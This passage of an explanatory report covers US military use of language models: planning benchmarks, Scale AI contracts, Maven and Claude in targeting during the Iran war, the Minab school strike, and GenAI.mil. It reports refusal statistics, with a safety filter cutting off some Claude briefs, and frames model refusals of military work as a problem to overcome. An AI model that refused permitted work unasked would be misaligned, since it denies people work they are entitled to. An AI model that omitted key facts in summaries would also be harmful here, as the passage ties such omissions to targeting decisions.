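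Newer experiments have not settled the matter. In May 2026 the Air Force joined tools from different companies into a single process that identified possible actions, matched weapons to them and built plans around the matches. One captain said that a task had taken his team up to an hour a week earlier, and that they could now do five or six in the same time, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis of the data was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous successes. The official account of a further DASH event, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, has no accuracy figures either.

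### Planning from incomplete documents

Scale AI itself produced the most informative recent test of language models on military planning. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models, though not Defense Llama, on mission analysis, the early stage of planning when a staff reads the orders and intelligence and defines the problem, before anyone proposes a course of action. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. Each model wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words, and a language model graded it against a list of what a competent staff would include or avoid. The test had 1,257 of these requirements in all.

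The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements. Meta owns part of Scale AI, but a grading model from Google also ranked Muse Spark first, and Scale AI has published the documents, requirements and graded briefs for others to check. Across all the models, briefs included 58% of the required points that were stated outright in a single document, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those that the writer had to infer.

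About 60% of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. Checking each sentence of a brief for accuracy would therefore miss most of its failures. The models did worst at listing the information a commander still needs before deciding, where they met only 31% of the requirements. Munitions experts had criticised the same weakness in the advertised answer. On average, each brief also contained three to five errors of commission, such as treating an uncertain intelligence judgement as a confirmed fact.

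Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs to compare these with, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. A human staff might also miss many of the requirements, so readers cannot tell from the 62% whether the best model is better or worse than officers. Experts also sometimes disagree on what meets a requirement. Four trained planners who graded the same 190 items split two against two on 26 of them. The grading model agreed with the majority on 78% of the rest.

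The test also gives some idea of how often current models refuse military work, the problem Scale AI built Defense Llama to solve. A safety filter cut off nine of the 50 briefs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, all in two of the ten crises. The other 19 models completed every brief without special training to stop them refusing, though no task involved choosing a bomb for a particular building.

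## How the US military has used language models since 2024

Wes Bryant, the retired targeting officer who criticised the advertised answer, told The Intercept in November 2024 that "no U.S. targeting cell or operational unit" was using a language model like Defense Llama to choose weapons or limit collateral damage. He said anyone who suggested it would be "promptly laughed out of the room".

Bryant had left the Air Force and could not have known what every unit was doing, but no public evidence has since contradicted his claim about that month. His prediction of laughter has held up less well, because fifteen months later the United States went to war with Iran using targeting software that included a language model. How far this counts against Bryant depends on whether the model chose weapons, ranked targets, drafted plans or did office work, and the public record is much fuller for some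 of these tasks than for others.

### Scale AI's planning contracts

Scale AI's best-documented military work since Defense Llama is in planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon organisation based in Silicon Valley, awarded the company a prototype contract for a system called Thunderforge. Thunderforge's first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. According to Defense One (2025), they would use it for "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment". These tasks are very different from choosing a bomb for a particular building. The unit did not disclose the contract's price.

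Thunderforge combines Scale AI's agents (programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision) with Lattice, a system from the weapons company Anduril that merges data from drones and other sensors. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Microsoft would supply language model technology. In its announcement, Scale AI promised that the agents would work "always under human oversight" and said that Anduril was building "Scale AI's LLM capability" into Lattice. That capability could be Defense Llama or something else.

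In September 2025 Scale AI won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $100 million. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported in May that the department had raised it fivefold. The company's work is to sift data and help with decisions. Dan Tadross, who now leads Scale AI's public sector business, said the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first agreement and called the new one proof that the department was eager to adopt the technology.

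He is probably right about the department's eagerness. If it had nearly used up the first agreement in eight months, its staff wanted more of what Scale AI sells. But a buyer can want more of a tool because it is fast, because the alternatives are worse or because senior leaders have ordered everyone to adopt AI, all without anyone having counted the tool's wrong answers. The new figure may also be a ceiling, as the old one was, and part of the money is for handling data, which Scale AI did long before it sold a military chatbot.

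No known public report describes a unit using Defense Llama for real work, under these contracts or any others. Secrecy does not fully explain this absence, because reporters have learned a good deal about Anthropic's Claude, another language model that ran on classified networks.

### Ranking targets in the war with Iran

Anthropic's Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces Maven to a Pentagon project founded in 2017, and much of the platform does not need a language model. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Claude was added to Maven in late 2024. Bryant gave his assurance at about the same time.

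The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, confirmed that it was using a range of AI tools. Its commander, Adm. Brad Cooper, said that these tools could reduce some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that people would always make the final decision to shoot.

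The public evidence is strongest on the ranking of targets. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that Maven had suggested targets during the planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Two people familiar with Maven told the Post that pairing it with Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations.

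Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder wrote that Claude, embedded in Maven, had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026) described an even smaller role in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, with Claude scanning and summarising documents for Maven to use.

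The larger claim looks the weakest, because a thousand is also the number of targets US forces struck that day, and American planners had been building target lists for a war with Iran for decades. The two smaller roles are compatible, and both matter. An officer who reads a summary instead of ten reports will rank targets without the information the summary left out, and omission was the most common fault when Scale AI tested language models on planning documents.

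In March 2026, a defense official also described to MIT Technology Review how chatbots might rank targets for people to review. The official was describing what the technology could do, so this does not confirm that anyone in the Iran campaign asked a chatbot to rank targets.

### Choosing the weapon

Two accounts of Maven come closer to contradicting Bryant. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's AI chief has said that the system generated courses of action that included which munitions to use. Albergotti wrote that Maven helps staff set priorities for how to hit a target, "from the fuel required to the munitions used". The military therefore uses software that proposes weapons for real targets, and nobody appears to have dismissed it as absurd.

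Neither account shows that a language model picks the munition. Maven could choose munitions with conventional software that checks which aircraft and bombs are available, as some of the tools in the Air Force's experiments may have done. Maven also starts with intelligence about a particular site, whereas the user in Scale AI's advertisement supplied only the building material. Bryant made the narrow claim that no unit used a language model to make weaponeering decisions. The record since 2024 does not refute that claim, although the military has come much closer to using language models this way.

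His remark also covered limiting collateral damage. The Post, the Times and Albergotti describe one strike for which someone's estimate of civilian harm was catastrophically wrong, but they do not describe a language model making such an estimate before a strike in Iran.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian officials said at least 175 people died, most of them children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it, but a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

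More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) connected the strike with older worries about software that helps select targets.

However, The New York Times reported on 11 March that, according to the preliminary findings of a military investigation, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still labelled the building as military. Investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data software were to blame, but officials said that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that an ordinary human mistake was more likely. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti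 much the same a week later.

The Decoder later relayed a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen and the military's systems did not share data. CNN's sources, as cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The platform for developing targets had built-in alerts, so if that account is right, the software raised a correct warning and people overrode it.

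Albergotti also argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. That may be true, but the military already had Maven and Claude when it struck the building, and such tools can prevent a mistake like this only if someone runs the check and acts on the result.

AI could also have contributed without choosing the target. Three people familiar with military vetting told the Post that older targets may not have received a fresh review, given the speed and scale of the campaign, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Maven is part of the reason for that speed. With it, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). By those figures, each person is responsible for a hundred times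 as much work, so every target gets less human attention unless the software makes checking faster by the same factor. Witnesses told a congressional hearing in September that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

It is still unclear whether any of this happened at Minab. The officials who blamed human error spoke anonymously about an unfinished investigation, and some may have wanted to protect a programme they valued. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not formally released the investigation's findings, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

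Outsiders know about Minab because a destroyed school leaves witnesses, videos and satellite images. They could not tell if a bomb was larger than necessary or an empty warehouse was ranked above a missile battery. Secrecy also hides successes, because if Claude had drawn an officer's attention to a clinic and the officer had removed it from the target list, the only record would be classified. Calculating an error rate requires the number of mistakes and the number of attempts, and the public has neither. The Pentagon and its suppliers have become more open about Maven, and CSIS notes that they now publish video demonstrations, but they choose what the videos show.

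### Office work on GenAI.mil

Far more military staff use language models for paperwork. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, cleared for sensitive but unclassified material. OpenAI says the intended tasks include summarising policy documents, drafting contracting materials and writing compliance checklists.

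Fortune (2026) quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that a report to Congress that would otherwise take staff 200 hours could take five. This is one official's estimate, and a mistake in such a report is far easier to correct than a mistake in an airstrike.

The official user numbers for GenAI.mil are not quite consistent. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, counted more than 1.6 million users in the platform's first six months. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported the higher figure at the start of July. In late September, a senior official still put the total at 1.7 million, out of about 3 million personnel, and estimated that half a million of them used generative AI almost every day, as Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts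 about half a million 'power users'*. The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported another official's claim of that weekly figure. If both officials were counting people in the same way, the two figures cannot both be right, because the platform would have had more users in one week than in its whole existence.

By any of these counts, use has grown greatly since the start of 2025, when roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. But the counts don't distinguish users who get right answers from those who get wrong ones, and they include people who have little choice. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff had to run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. The official wanted to force people to learn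 the skill, which is a reasonable aim, but such a rule raises the user count whether or not the tool helps.

### Several models, mixed verdicts

Claude was never available on GenAI.mil, and during 2026 the Pentagon removed it from most classified systems. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms prohibiting its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled against the designation in August, but a second case was still pending in September. Michael told reporters that by then about 90% of the classified work, including all of Maven's, had moved to other companies' models.

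He said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, depending on a single model had been a mistake. Vincent also reported him saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He was relaying other people's preferences while his department was in court against Anthropic, and neither speed nor popularity measures accuracy. Because the supplier has changed, even a full and favourable record of Claude's work in the Iran campaign would be of little use in judging the models that have replaced it.

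In 2024 Scale AI adapted a downloadable model because commercial ones refused to answer military questions. By 2026 the developers of leading commercial models were supplying versions tuned for government, so the Pentagon had less need for an intermediary such as Scale AI to adapt a model.

Officials who used the new versions on GenAI.mil disagreed about them in September. One, who required staff to use AI, said it was "not perfect" but used it for as much as possible. Another warned against overselling it and said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours on government systems. That official complained about missing features, such as access to an email inbox, not about wrong answers.

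In November, two technology officials described different limits for military AI. Paul Damchik, who advises the Army's intelligence staff, said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place", but that suppliers kept overpromising on automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today". Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, called AI an aid to people, not a replacement for them. Both spoke at an industry forum and gave no error rates (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*). Still, Damchik's distinction is sensible. When software labels an object in a photograph as a tank, an analyst can check the label against the photograph. Working out what a building is for, who is inside it and whether to attack it is analysis, and the munitions experts had wanted answers to questions of that kind before anyone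 chose a bomb.
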